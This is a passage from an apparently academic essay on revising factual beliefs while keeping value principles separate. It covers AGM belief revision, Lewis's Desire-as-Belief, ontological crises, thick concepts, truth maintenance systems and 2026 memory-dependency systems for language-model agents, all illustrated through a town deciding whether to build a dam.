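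Isaac Levi's solution is to keep conditionals out of K. He holds that they are neither true nor false but express how an agent would revise its beliefs, so an agent can accept a conditional without believing it as a fact. K + p then contains no conditionals to carry over to the larger belief set, so step 3 fails. Lindström objects that Levi's version gives no way to evaluate nested conditionals, such as "if the town builds the dam, then if the salmon die, it should tear the dam down".

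Lindström treats conditionals as true or false but lets their meaning depend on the speaker's beliefs. Someone who knows that Bizet was French, but not where Verdi came from, can reasonably say that if the two were compatriots, Verdi was French. Someone who knows only that Verdi was Italian can just as reasonably say that if they were compatriots, Bizet was Italian. A third person who knows both nationalities shouldn't simply combine the two conditionals. Lindström proves that on this reading the Ramsey test is compatible with keeping old beliefs when new information doesn't contradict them. The approach also covers nested conditionals. The disadvantage for a database is that the same stored sentence can mean something different after every correction.

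Others give up K∗4. Some replace revision with update, which does not satisfy K∗4, but update is the wrong operation for correcting an error, as the example of the two closed rooms showed. Rott's proposal is more limited. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that extending K∗4 from factual sentences to nested conditionals was a mistake, and shows that one such conditional works just like "might". A town with no opinion about graves accepts that there might be graves in the valley. If it learns that there are none, it has to give up that "might" sentence, even though the news is compatible with all its factual beliefs.

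No solution is generally accepted. The July 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief revision still reports that no AGM-style operation is widely recognized as handling conditionals adequately.

A system with a shared factual base does not need a general solution. It can store ¬s → ¬r as a standing rule in the stewardship principles and use the Ramsey test only as a procedure for answering questions. To find out what follows if the salmon die, it revises a copy of B by ¬s, applies the principles, reports the verdict and discards the copy. K∗4 then applies only to factual sentences. This is close to Levi's solution, except that the system also has explicit rules for working out the answer.

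This procedure also helps a developer decide which conditionals belong among the principles. Under stewardship, "if the salmon die, the dam is wrong" holds whatever else the town learns. Under welfare, it stops holding when the town learns about the floods, so it is a derived verdict and the system should recompute it after each correction. To tell which kind a conditional is, a developer can add various facts to the copy and check whether the conditional still holds.

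### Goodness as a degree of belief

Another way to combine facts and values is to include "the dam would be good" in the probability function. A new survey would then change the system's confidence in this sentence in the same way as its confidence in any other. The philosopher David Lewis examined the idea in two papers, in 1988 and 1996. Write A° for "A is good". Lewis's *Desire-as-Belief* thesis holds that for any rational agent,

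V(A) = P(A°),

where V is desirability, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Lewis offered the thesis as a way of opposing David Hume, who held that no belief by itself requires a desire, and then argued that the thesis is false.

Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, describe both of Lewis's refutations. The simpler one goes as follows:

1. By the thesis, V(A) = P(A°).
2. Learning that A is true does not change how desirable A is. This assumption is called *Invariance*.
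3. The thesis must still hold after the agent learns A. The probability of A° is then P(A° | A), so by Invariance V(A) = P(A° | A).
4. Therefore P(A°) = P(A° | A), which means that A and A° are probabilistically independent.
5. Ordinary conditioning can destroy this independence, so the thesis cannot survive all rational changes of belief.

For an example of the last step, let A be "the council will build the dam". Suppose a well-informed friend says that either the council will build it or building it would be good. The numbers below are illustrative.

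| | Before | After learning "A or A°" |
|---|---|---|
| A and A° | 0.3 | 0.375 |
| A but not A° | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| A° but not A | 0.3 | 0.375 |
| neither | 0.2 | 0 |
| Probability of A° | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Probability of A° given A | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The friend's remark rules out the last of the four cases and scales up the other three. Step 1 now requires the dam's desirability to be 0.75, while step 3 requires it to be 0.6.

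Lewis thought conditioning too basic to give up, so he rejected the thesis. Hájek and Pettit note that requiring only rough equality or proportionality would not save it, because the gap can be large in either direction. Lewis's earlier refutation used Jeffrey conditioning. When uncertain evidence arrives, the probability of A° changes as a linear function, while the desirability of A changes as a ratio of two such functions, so the two do not stay equal except in trivial cases. John Collins proved a similar result for yes-or-no beliefs, so the problem remains even without probabilities.

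### Replies to Lewis

Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*, reject step 2. They point out that Invariance is false in Jeffrey's decision theory, which Lewis was using. In that theory a logical truth has a constant desirability, usually 0, because learning it tells you nothing new. Suppose building the dam is 84 better than not building it, and the two are equally likely. Then building has a desirability of 42 and not building has a desirability of −42, which average to 0. If the chance of building rises to 0.9, the desirabilities become 8.4 and −75.6. The gap is still 84, but building is less desirable than before because people already expect it.

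Someone who thinks goodness is objective may find this odd, since the dam does not become a worse idea as it becomes more likely. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that only the numerical scale has changed, and worlds are still ranked in the same order from better to worse.

Lewis argued for Invariance on the grounds that a fully specific possibility already includes what would be good, so an agent can read its value from the description. Bradley and Stefánsson object that this requires propositions that state their own goodness. They prefer a framework by Bradley and List that pairs each factual world with a separate evaluative world. In it, factual propositions can be good or bad, but the question of whether it would be good for something to be good does not arise. The thesis can be stated in this framework without assuming Invariance.

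But the simple thesis has another problem. Bradley and Stefánsson imagine that two friends, Ann and Bob, fall overboard. You are almost certain that saving either one would be good. Saving both is about twice as desirable as saving one, but a probability cannot be twice a number close to 1. With six friends in the water, the thesis would limit your confidence that saving any particular one is good to about one in six. Bradley and Stefánsson conclude that goodness must have degrees, and that rational desire should match the *expected* degree of goodness. They show that this is consistent with decision theory if the content of a sentence about value can change with the agent's state of mind.

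Hájek and Pettit had already used that idea against Lewis, who assumes that A° is the same proposition before and after the evidence arrives. But if "good" means roughly "I approve of it", the proposition that something is good depends on the speaker's attitudes. Likewise, if the right option is the one with the most expected goodness by the agent's own probabilities, the proposition that an option is right depends on those probabilities. New evidence can then change A° as well as its probability, so Lewis's proof fails. This reply is much like Lindström's treatment of conditionals, and Hájek and Pettit say that an earlier debate about conditionals inspired them.

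Lewis foresaw this reply and thought it too easy, because if A° can mean anything, one can almost always find some proposition with the right probability. The reply may also rule out disagreement. If one person says the dam is good and another says it isn't, but each is only reporting an attitude, both can be right. Hájek and Pettit answer that people who assume their minds work alike can treat a difference in attitude as a sign that somebody has made a mistake. This answer is less convincing for a pluralistic model, in which perspectives may differ without anyone being mistaken.

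Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’*, grants Invariance but denies that A and A° are logically independent. Let H be "a good state of affairs obtains". It is trivially good for H to be true and trivially not good for it to be false, so by the thesis V(H) = 1 and V(¬H) = 0. The average of the two, weighted by probability, gives a logical truth a desirability of P(H). Conditioning on A then yields

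P(A°) = V(A) = P(H | A).

On this account, the probability of "the dam is good" is the probability of a good outcome (H) given the dam (A). This probability is already conditional on A, so learning A cannot change it, and independence always holds. Each agent may have a different H, so the account allows for several perspectives. However, Campbell's proof is incompatible with Bradley and Stefánsson's reply because it lets the desirability of a logical truth vary with P(H).

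The weak point is that A° is meant to be a proposition, and there may be no proposition with the required probability. Suppose the town will build a dam, build a weir or do nothing, each with probability 1/3, and only the weir would be good. Given that the town builds something, the probability of a good outcome is 1/2. But any set of these outcomes has a probability of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so no such set can be the proposition "building something is good".

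A finer division of the outcomes would fix this example, but an earlier theorem by Lewis (1976) raises a more general difficulty. If P(A°) = P(H | A) held for every probability function, including those that result from conditioning on H or on ¬H, then P(A° | H) would be 1 and P(A° | ¬H) would be 0. P(A°) would then equal P(H) whatever A is, so building the dam would be exactly as good as not building it. Campbell anticipates an objection based on this theorem and replies that this objection differs from the argument Lewis gave and that its soundness is disputed.

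Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, offer three further replies to Lewis's refutation. The first is to restate the thesis in causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it would bring about instead of what it is evidence for. The second is that the refutation applies only to impossibly idealized agents, and the third is that decision theory cannot express the view Lewis was attacking. Bradley and Stefánsson argue that the case of Ann and Bob also refutes the simple causal version of the thesis.

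The replies differ on which step fails, but none shows that a system can safely store "the dam is good" as a fixed sentence and update it as it would a factual prediction. A safer design computes goodness from probabilities and utilities, as in the earlier dam calculation, so the system has no separate belief about goodness that could become inconsistent with them.

### When a better model lacks the old concepts

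Computing goodness this way assumes that the utilities still apply to the states the facts describe, but a scientific discovery can remove those states from the model of the world. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers an agent whose goal is to keep part of a room at a certain temperature, where temperature is defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, and may not appear at all, its goal no longer has a clear meaning. An *ontology* is the set of states and objects in an agent's model of the world. An *ontological crisis* is the problem of carrying a goal over to a new ontology.

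One way to avoid the crisis is to define the goal in terms of the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people care about what happens in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent might manipulate.

De Blanc's own method translates the agent's old utility function, U, into one for its new model. Each model has a finite number of hidden states. At every step, the agent acts, the state changes with probabilities that depend on the action, and the agent receives an observation that depends on the resulting state. A map φ assigns each state in the new model a probability distribution over states in the old model. The new utility of a state is the average of U under that distribution.

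To find φ, de Blanc also looks for a map ψ in the other direction, and chooses the pair that makes the two models imitate each other as closely as possible. Let Tˣ be the matrix of transition probabilities for action x, and O the matrix of observation probabilities, with subscript 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one. The method minimizes

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(O₁ ‖ O₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(O₀ ‖ O₁ψ).

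D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over the columns of the matrices. It measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another. The first term translates a new state into old ones, predicts the result of an action with the old model, and translates the prediction back. It is small if the translated prediction is close to the new model's. The second term compares what the two models predict the agent will observe, and the last two terms make the same comparisons in reverse. The observation terms here follow de Blanc's description because each one in the paper's displayed formula has an extra factor that makes the matrix sizes incompatible.

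In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc ran a simple search ten times from random starting points, and the best result was approximately this:

| New square | Matching old square | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal had been old square 3 |
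|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent still wants to stand at the right end, as most people would expect. The same map also produces the less obvious result in the last column. An agent that wanted to stand in the third square from the left would now prefer the fourth, because the map treats the third square as one step from the right end. If the agent cared about being three squares from the left, the translation is wrong.

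De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and computationally impractical for large models. It also uses only the structure of the two models, not the purpose of the utility function. Suppose biologists find that the valley's "salmon run" is two separate populations, a small one in spring and a large one in autumn, and that the dam would destroy only the spring run. The old sentence s, "the salmon run will survive", no longer has a clear truth value. A map based on prediction would probably match the survival of the autumn run alone with the survival of the whole run, because the yearly fish counts would hardly change. Stewardship would then favor the dam. But the stewards may have cared most about the spring run, and better predictions would never reveal this.

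After a discovery like this, the principles cannot all stay fixed, because a rule that mentions s has to change once s has dropped out of the factual vocabulary. The system can keep its verdicts for the clear cases, where both populations survive or both die. For the unclear case, it should give no stewardship verdict until people who hold that perspective have decided how to restate the rule. The perspectives may need different translations, since a welfare economist may care only about the total number of fish. These differences need not cause a dispute about the facts, because every translation can start from the same new description of the river.

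Later work in AI safety discusses the problem under other names. Nate Soares, in *The Value Learning Problem*, calls it *ontology identification*. His example is a system that learns from data about carbon atoms how to make diamond, and must still recognize diamond after it adopts a different model of physics. Stuart Armstrong calls a broader version *model splintering*, and suggests that a system should detect when its concepts stop applying and then become more cautious.

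### Words that describe and evaluate

Some words both describe and evaluate, without any scientific discovery being involved. Bernard Williams called concepts like cruelty, courage and treachery *thick*, in contrast to *thin* concepts like good and wrong, which say little about what a thing is like. Hilary Putnam, in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002), used "cruel" to argue that facts and values are entangled. A historian who explains a rebellion by saying that the king was cruel seems to be stating a fact. A parent who calls a teacher cruel is clearly criticizing the teacher.

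If Putnam is right, "flooding the village would be cruel" cannot safely be included in a shared factual base. People with different values may disagree about it even if they agree on everything else that will happen, and anyone who accepts it seems committed to some objection to the flooding.

R. M. Hare defended the *separatist* reply that a thick concept has two parts. "Cruel" might mean "causes deep suffering", plus an expression of disapproval. A system could then store the suffering as a fact and the disapproval as a principle. Putnam objected that this description picks out the wrong cases. Before anesthesia, surgeons caused terrible pain without being cruel. Changing the description to "causes needless suffering" brings back a value judgment, because deciding what is needless requires judging which goals are worth the pain. John McDowell had argued more generally that an outsider who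 did not understand the evaluative point of a thick concept might be unable to apply it to new cases.

Separatists reply that the difficulty of finding a neutral synonym does not show that the word itself carries an evaluation. Pekka Väyrynen, for instance, argues that the evaluation usually comes from how people use thick words in conversation, not from what the words mean. And two acts that are alike in every other respect cannot differ in cruelty, so a sufficiently detailed description of an act should contain whatever makes it cruel, even if no short neutral definition exists.

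For a shared factual base, this last point matters more than the dispute about meaning. The base can record how many families will have to move, how much warning they will get and what will happen to those who refuse. Each perspective can include its own standard for cruelty among its principles. The same approach works for "the villagers consented". The base would record who came to the meeting, what the officials told them and how they voted, and each perspective's principles would include a standard for what counts as consent.

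This approach needs detailed information, which is not always available. If the only evidence about an eviction is a witness who says that the guards were cruel, the base can record that the witness said so, but there will be little else to judge the eviction by from any perspective. Values also influence which details people think to write down. A clerk who has never considered that pressure from an employer might undermine consent may not record who worked for the dam company. The recorded facts could then be accurate and acceptable to everyone, but leave out what is needed to reach a verdict from one perspective.

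## Truth maintenance: recording which reasons support which conclusions

A truth maintenance system records the reasons for each conclusion. When a fact changes, the program follows these records to the conclusions that depend on it and reconsiders only those. A system with a shared factual base could instead derive every verdict again after every correction. That is easy with four facts about a dam, but with thousands of facts and many perspectives it repeats a lot of work, since most corrections affect only a few verdicts.

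### Doyle's justification-based system

Jon Doyle published an influential early truth maintenance system in 1979. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) describes the design as dividing a reasoning program into a problem solver, which draws inferences, and a truth maintenance system, which records them and determines what to believe.

Every sentence has a *node*, which is *in* if the program treats the sentence as true and *out* if it doesn't. A *justification* records one inference. It has an *in-list* and an *out-list* of nodes, and it is valid when every node on the in-list is in and every node on the out-list is out. A node needs at least one valid justification to be in.

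The out-list allows beliefs by default. The town can believe that the salmon will survive because the old study found that they will, as long as it has no reason to believe that they will die. The justification for this belief has the study's finding on its in-list and "the salmon will die" on its out-list.

The system treats s and d, the opposing claims about the salmon, as separate nodes. A sentence that is out lacks a supporting reason but need not be false, so if both are out, the town has no opinion about the salmon. This gives the program a simple way to represent contraction, which means giving up a belief without accepting its opposite. For example, when the consent forms go missing, c ("the villagers consented") goes out, and "the villagers refused" stays out too.

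In the table, each perspective has its own verdict nodes.

| Node | Justification | Start | After the fish survey | After withdrawing c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s: the salmon survive | in-list: o; out-list: d | in | out | out |
| d: the salmon die | in-list: new survey | out | in | in |
| Welfare approval | in-list: p, s | in | out | out |
| Stewardship approval | in-list: s | in | out | out |
| Stewardship opposition | in-list: d | out | in | in |
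| Rights approval | in-list: c; or in-list: t | in | in | in |

The new survey brings d in, which invalidates the only justification for s. The program follows the links from s to the welfare and stewardship approvals, finds no other valid justification for either, and marks both out. It never visits the rights approval, because no link leads there from s. When the town later withdraws c, the program visits the rights approval, finds the second justification through t, and keeps it in.

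### Circular support

Two beliefs can continue to justify each other after the original reason for both is gone. Suppose salmon attract anglers, the anglers keep a fishing lodge in business, and the lodge attracts anglers. If the town stops believing there are salmon, the lodge is still a reason to believe anglers will come, and the anglers are still a reason to believe the lodge will stay in business. A program that checked the justifications one at a time would find nothing wrong and would keep both beliefs, along with any welfare verdict that counted the lodge's income.

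Doyle's system therefore requires *well-founded* support: no node may depend on itself, even through a long chain of other nodes. A program can enforce this by setting aside every belief whose current support depends on s, then restoring only those it can support with the beliefs that remain. It doesn't restore the beliefs about the anglers and the lodge, because the remaining beliefs don't support them.

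### Dependency-directed backtracking

Resolving a contradiction is harder than retracting one fact, because the program must first find out which belief to give up. If the town believes both p and s by default, the engineer's finding that they cannot both be true produces a contradiction, which the program records with p, s and the engineer's report on its in-list.

*Dependency-directed backtracking* traces the contradiction back through its justifications and considers only the assumptions that contributed to it, here p and s. A simple search program would instead undo its most recent assumption, even an unrelated one about who owns the valley. If backtracking selects s for retraction, it adds a justification for d, which is on s's out-list, and includes p in the new justification's in-list. So d comes in and s goes out. If the town later gives up the price forecast behind p, this justification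 for d fails and s comes back in.

The records narrow the choice to p and s but give no reason to prefer either. A shared entrenchment ordering could determine the choice.

Backtracking is risky if the perspectives share a verdict node. After the fish survey, the stewardship perspective implies that building is wrong, and the rights perspective implies that it is right. If the town had stored these verdicts as contradictory sentences, without separating the perspectives, the program would search for a factual assumption to retract. It could retract the assumption that the villagers consented, and then the assumption that the valley is publicly owned, to resolve a disagreement about values.

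### De Kleer's assumption-based system

Doyle's system keeps a single consistent set of beliefs at a time. This was a problem for de Kleer, who worked on programs that find faults in electronic circuits and needed to compare incompatible explanations side by side. De Kleer's alternative stores, with each conclusion, every combination of assumptions that would support it. It uses these terms:

- An *assumption* is a decision to assume something.
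- An *environment* is a set of assumptions.
- A node n *holds* in an environment E if E and the recorded justifications J together entail it: E, J ⊢ n.
- A *nogood* is an environment that leads to a contradiction.
- The *label* of a node lists the smallest consistent environments in which it holds.

A correct label has four properties. It contains no nogoods (consistency), the node follows from each listed environment (soundness), every consistent environment in which the node holds includes a listed one (completeness), and no listed environment includes another (minimality).

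Adopting a set of value principles is also a decision, so each perspective's principles can be an assumption. De Kleer's paper does not discuss values, but its machinery needs no changes for this. Let W, S and R be the decisions to adopt the welfare, stewardship and rights principles, and let p, s, d, c and t be factual assumptions. The rules of the dam case become five justifications:

| Justification | Environment it contributes |
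|---|---|
| W, p, s ⇒ build | {W, p, s} |
| S, s ⇒ build | {S, s} |
| R, c ⇒ build | {R, c} |
| R, t ⇒ build | {R, t} |
| S, d ⇒ oppose | {S, d} |

To compute a label, the program goes through the justifications for a node. For each one it takes an environment from the label of every antecedent and forms their union, in all possible combinations. It then deletes any result that contains a nogood or a smaller environment. Each antecedent here is a single assumption, so the label of "build" is

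{W, p, s}, {S, s}, {R, c}, {R, t}.

The environments must include W, S and R. Without them, the four environments would be {p, s}, {s}, {c} and {t}, and the minimality rule would delete {p, s} because it contains {s}, removing the record that welfare also depends on lower bills.

If the fish survey leads the town to make {s} a nogood, the program deletes the first two environments and the label shrinks to {R, c}, {R, t}. Stewardship supports "oppose" through {S, d}. Welfare supports neither conclusion, which is correct until someone weighs the bills against the fish.

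The missing consent forms require only contraction, so the town *deactivates* c by leaving it out of the environment it queries. Under the rights perspective, that environment is now {R, p, d, t}, which still contains {R, t}, so "build" still holds. The town can check a verdict with this subset test alone, without relabelling.

Removing a nogood from De Kleer's system can take a lot of computation, because the program has to restore any more specific nogoods it had discarded and may have to recompute every label. If a recount might show that the salmon survive after all, it is better to record only {s, d} as a nogood, since the salmon cannot both survive and die. The town then moves from the environment {p, s, c, t} to {p, d, c, t} after the survey, and back again after such a recount, while the labels stay the same. The program can also use the labels to answer hypothetical questions such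 as "what would stewardship imply if the salmon died?" without revising a copy of the factual base, provided that somebody specifies which other facts to assume.

### Keeping rival principles apart

With several sets of principles in one network, a conclusion can end up depending on a mixture of them. Suppose the rights perspective has a further rule that if building is right, the town must pay the families who have to move. The obvious way to record it is R, build ⇒ pay. But "build" also has support from welfare and stewardship, so the label of "pay" becomes

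{R, W, p, s}, {R, S, s}, {R, c}, {R, t}.

The first two environments are mixtures. If the town had to give up both c and t, the environment {R, W, p, s} would still support the payment, although the dam would no longer be acceptable on rights grounds and welfare has no rule about payments.

Making {W, S}, {W, R} and {S, R} nogoods fixes this, because no environment can then contain two perspectives. The label of "pay" reduces to {R, c}, {R, t}. De Kleer's implementation handles such pairs with little computation, because each assumption has a bit string marking the assumptions it conflicts with. Someone who wants to combine welfare with rights can add a fourth perspective, with its own rules for cases where the two conflict.

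Marking "build" and "oppose" as contradictory is not enough, because on its own this would let people's values settle a factual question about fish. It would create the nogoods {R, S, c, d} and {R, S, t, d}, so anyone who adopted both rights and stewardship and believed the villagers had consented would have to rule out d.

Once the pairs of principles are nogoods, it is safe and useful to mark the two verdicts as contradictory. Any new nogood that contains one set of principles along with some facts then indicates a problem within that perspective. For example, if a developer had cached the stewardship approval as a rule that holds regardless of the facts, the program would report {S, d} as a nogood. A developer can also search the labels of factual sentences for W, S or R. If one appears, a value has become part of the support for a fact.

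### The cost of complete labels

With n assumptions there are 2ⁿ environments, and a label can grow exponentially. Suppose a verdict needs 20 facts and each fact has two independent sources. Choosing one source for each fact gives 2²⁰ (1,048,576) environments. None contains another, so the label must list them all.

De Kleer argues that such cases are rare in practice and that the system remains usable with a thousand assumptions, because most combinations never come up and small nogoods rule out many others. Still, labels tend to grow combinatorially as problems become more complex. Adding perspectives contributes little to this growth as long as they cannot mix, because the label of "build" is then just the sum of what each perspective contributes.

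Doyle's system needs much less storage, since each node has a single status, but every hypothetical question requires relabelling. The system may well be enough for a town that keeps one agreed account of the river and wants current verdicts. De Kleer similarly describes the older systems as suited to finding one solution and the newer one as suited to finding all of them.

### Recorded reasons and inferred reasons

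In AGM, an entrenchment ordering determines whether a verdict survives the loss of a fact. The stewardship approval remained after s was withdrawn if "the salmon survive or building is right" was more entrenched than s. A truth maintenance system withdraws the approval because its only justification has failed, and nobody has to rank that disjunction.

Recording reasons also prevents the mistake about the trout, in which a recount of salmon alone brought back the belief that the trout would survive. In a truth maintenance system, that belief (u) and s each have a justification from the study, so both go out when the study is discredited. The recount gives a new justification only for s, so u stays out.

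But recorded reasons cannot replace an ordering, because they show only what follows from giving up the fish study, not whether to give up the study or the price forecast. A system could use one shared ordering to choose which fact to give up, then use the records to find the verdicts that depended on it.

The records also depend on wording. AGM requires logically equivalent sentences to have the same effect, while a truth maintenance system treats every sentence as an unanalyzed symbol. If one clerk enters "the salmon will die" and another enters "the run will not survive", the system stores two unrelated nodes unless the problem solver matches them. It also has only the inferences that somebody has recorded, whereas an AGM belief set contains every consequence of its members.

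Almeida and Casals describe the early systems as practical but lacking a theory to show whether they behaved rationally. They argue that these systems, whose designers cared about speed and about handling changes one at a time, may contain useful ideas for implementing AGM.

### Outdated memories in language-model agents

The problem has returned with language-model agents, which use tools over many steps and often store notes from earlier sessions. A search for relevant notes can easily return one that was true when the agent wrote it but no longer is. STALE, a 2026 benchmark, tests whether agents notice when a note is out of date. Its three kinds of probe test whether an agent can work out the current state, resist a question that assumes the old one, and adapt its behavior without a reminder.

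In the benchmark's harder cases, called Type II, new information makes an earlier note outdated without mentioning it. For example, a traveler's new destination makes an earlier train recommendation useless, although nobody has mentioned the train. Finding the new information is often not enough. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a result from STALE in which a memory system called LightMem failed to adapt in 78.6% of the cases where it had already retrieved the updated evidence.

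Several systems from 2026 address this by recording or inferring dependencies. They differ most in where the dependency links come from.

### Links from human annotation

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, store an agent's memories as a graph with two kinds of link, "supports" and "used by". When new evidence arrives, a language model decides which memories it directly replaces. The program marks those as superseded and follows the links outward. It labels memories that a superseded one supports "needs verification", and decisions that used them "historical only". It deletes nothing, so the agent can still answer questions about the past. A separate check looks for questions that assume a superseded fact.

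The benchmark has 100 cases, each with six memories, one new piece of evidence and three questions. PACMI answered 99% of the 300 questions correctly. The best baseline, modeled on A-MEM, a system that links related notes, answered 90% correctly. Almost all of the difference came from questions with an outdated assumption, where PACMI scored 97% and the baseline scored 71%. Another baseline, which simply rewrote old memories, answered 42% of the historical questions correctly.

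Following the links contributed little to this result. Removing that step raised errors from 3 to 11, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.0574). One likely reason is that the test was small. Each case had six memories and the prompt had room for five items, so the new evidence was usually in the prompt and the model could work out the consequences itself. Removing the check for outdated assumptions did far more harm, reducing overall accuracy to 83%.

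The benchmark's annotations told PACMI which memories supported which, so it did not have to discover these links. The baselines did not receive this information. Every case was also a chain of three memories, so PACMI's perfect score for finding affected memories shows only that the program followed the links correctly. Wang and colleagues state both limits and call for tests with links that a model has inferred or that someone has deliberately corrupted.

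No case in the benchmark has a conclusion with two independent reasons, and PACMI's rules would handle such a case badly. If c and t each supported the rights approval and the town withdrew c, the program would mark the approval as needing verification, even though t is enough by itself.

### Links that the model writes

Tether, from an overlapping team, has the language model write the links between reasons and conclusions. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* that an agent usually has its reasons in view when it reaches a verdict, but if one of them fails weeks later, the notice names only what failed. A report that a fish study was fraudulent, for instance, would probably not mention the dam.

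Their test uses an agent that publishes items such as software libraries. A library passes verification only if everything it is built on passes too, including the cryptographic keys that sign its components. Each time the agent records a verdict, the model also lists the exact versions the verdict depends on. Before the agent next reads its memory, a program searches all of it and changes any passing verdict to "not established" if anything it depends on has failed or has a newer version. As with contraction, the program does not conclude that the library fails, so the agent has to check it again.

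In simulated histories with 60 separate worlds, an agent using Tether published 0.3% (4 of 1,364) of the items whose failure lay further up the chain, and made 37% fewer checks than an agent that verified everything. An agent using the same memory without links published 62% of these items. Without links, an agent still published 25% of them when the model could see the entire store both while writing memories and while using them.

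Withdrawing every verdict after any failure was just as safe but needed 32% more checks. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which such a reset causes avoidable loss. One project has a finished implementation, another has an audit, and a joint release needs both. When the audit receipt becomes invalid, keeping the old plan gives an expected loss of 1/4. Correcting only the audit and the release reduces the loss to 0, while resetting both projects gives 1/8, because the agent needlessly repeats finished work in half the cases.

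Tether's results depend on the links being complete. In the main test, the user stated what an item depended on in the same session in which the agent verified it, and the model recorded 99.8% of the true links. A second test moved some of these statements to other sessions:

| When the user stated the dependencies | Links recorded | Failing dependents published |
|---|---|---|
| Same session as the verdict | 100% | 0.6% |
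| An earlier session | 84.0% | 9.4% |
| A later session | 65.8% | 22.1% |

The agent published 1 of 370 failing items when the chain of links was complete and 40 of 81 when a link was missing. Weaker models also published failing items in the original setting. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, as both writer and agent, published 30% of them because it missed some links and failed to record some of the failures.

### Conclusions with alternative reasons

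Tether treats a verdict's dependencies as a single list, and every item on it must stand. That fits software, but a single list cannot represent a rights approval that needs either c or t. *AutoResearch* (Kumar, Lagun and colleagues, 2026) describes a ledger for AI research agents that can represent such alternatives. Each scientific claim has one or more *support sets*. The claim stands as long as every item in at least one set stands and so do any premises the claim needs in every case. The ledger also tracks which sentences in a manuscript rest on which claims. A claim's support sets are the same as its label in de Kleer's system. The team tested the ledger and both kinds of truth maintenance on 3,600 simulated revisions. Both kinds of truth maintenance always found the right set of affected items, and the ledger did so in 3,551 revisions.

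On another set of simulated revisions with perfect links, the full ledger found every claim that had lost its support. A version that recorded each piece of evidence as a separate link found only 20.5% of them. For example, if the ledger recorded "p supports approval" and "s supports approval" separately, the welfare approval would remain after the salmon died, because lower bills alone would be enough to support it.

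The ledger relies on people or agents to declare these sets. To measure the effect of errors, Kumar and colleagues corrupted the links and counted the manuscript statements that should have been blocked but were not.

| Fault in the recorded links | Invalid statements that remained |
|---|---|
| 5% of true links missing | 17.2% |
| 10% of true links missing | 24.2% |
| All joint requirements recorded as separate reasons | 57.1% |
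| 10% false links added | 23.4% |
| 30% false links added | 61.2% |

Adding false links to Tether at random, about 20% more in total, caused extra checks but did not change its safety, because a longer list of requirements can only make a verdict easier to withdraw. In the ledger, a false link can look like an alternative reason and keep a claim in place after its real reasons have failed. A system that represents the rights perspective properly therefore needs accurate links as well as complete ones.

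The ledger has been tested on real corrections once. The team ran the old and new results from 13 historical changes in nine scientific software projects through it. In all 13 cases, the claim lost its support and the ledger flagged the outdated manuscript statement, then both the claim and the statement recovered when the new result replaced the old one. But the developers wrote the links between results and claims themselves, so the test does not show that a research agent would record the right links.

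### Inferring what a change affects

TRACE relies less on previously recorded links. It considers an agent that leaves a team, returns after four teammates have changed the shared plans, and must decide which of its old memories it can still use. The program first applies any explicit replacements. For changes that don't name the outdated memory, a language model scans recent events for anything that might undermine it, and a second step verifies each suspected dependency. The remaining memories must also pass checks on their source, their date, the agent's authority to use them and their relevance to its task.

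Xiong and colleagues compared TRACE with five other policies on STALE's Type II cases, using three language models. The table shows the average accuracy across the three kinds of probe.

| Model | TRACE | Best of the five other policies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 52.3% | 30.0% |
| Gemini-3-flash | 88.8% | 70.3% |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 54.4% | 26.9% |

Passing all three probes in the same case was harder, and TRACE did so in 39.0%, 84.2% and 42.9% of cases, respectively. It used about 2.3 times as many tokens, the units of text a model processes, as the lower-token policies. CUPMem, a system from the STALE project that revises memories when new information arrives, scored 80.6% to TRACE's 58.9% on a subset of cases with the Qwen model, but used about four times as many tokens as TRACE.

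A second test measured how often systems kept invalid information and how often they discarded valid information. The old information was still valid in half the cases and invalid in the other half. A policy of discarding everything rejected all the invalid information but kept none of the valid information. TRACE kept 92.6% to 98.3% of the valid information and rejected 98.4% to 99.5% of the invalid information. It had no consistent advantage on a third benchmark, Memora, where the updates explicitly replaced the old information.

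### Value principles in the records

None of these systems represents both facts and value principles. PACMI's graph can contain recommendations and decisions, but not the standard that makes a hotel a good choice for a particular traveler. Tether applies one fixed rule to every item. The ledger records decisions and the evidence behind them, but leaves people to judge whether the evidence justifies the claim.

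TRACE comes closest, because it takes into account the returning agent's role and obligations. The same memory can be admissible for one role but not another. But TRACE uses roles to determine which information an agent receives, not how the agent evaluates shared information. Two agents with different roles could therefore start from different facts, which a shared factual base is supposed to prevent.

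Truth maintenance can also record principles as reasons. Doyle pointed out that reason records apply to "all sorts of mental structures", not just beliefs. A developer could give Tether a node for each set of principles and list "rights principles, version 1" among the reasons for every rights verdict. If the people who hold that perspective amended their rule after finding graves in the valley, the program would withdraw the old rights verdicts for review and leave the welfare and stewardship verdicts unchanged. To keep principles fixed during factual corrections, the developer would also have to stop the program from ever choosing a principle to retract when it resolves a contradiction. The rights approval would also need support sets like the ledger's, so that it could still hold based on t.

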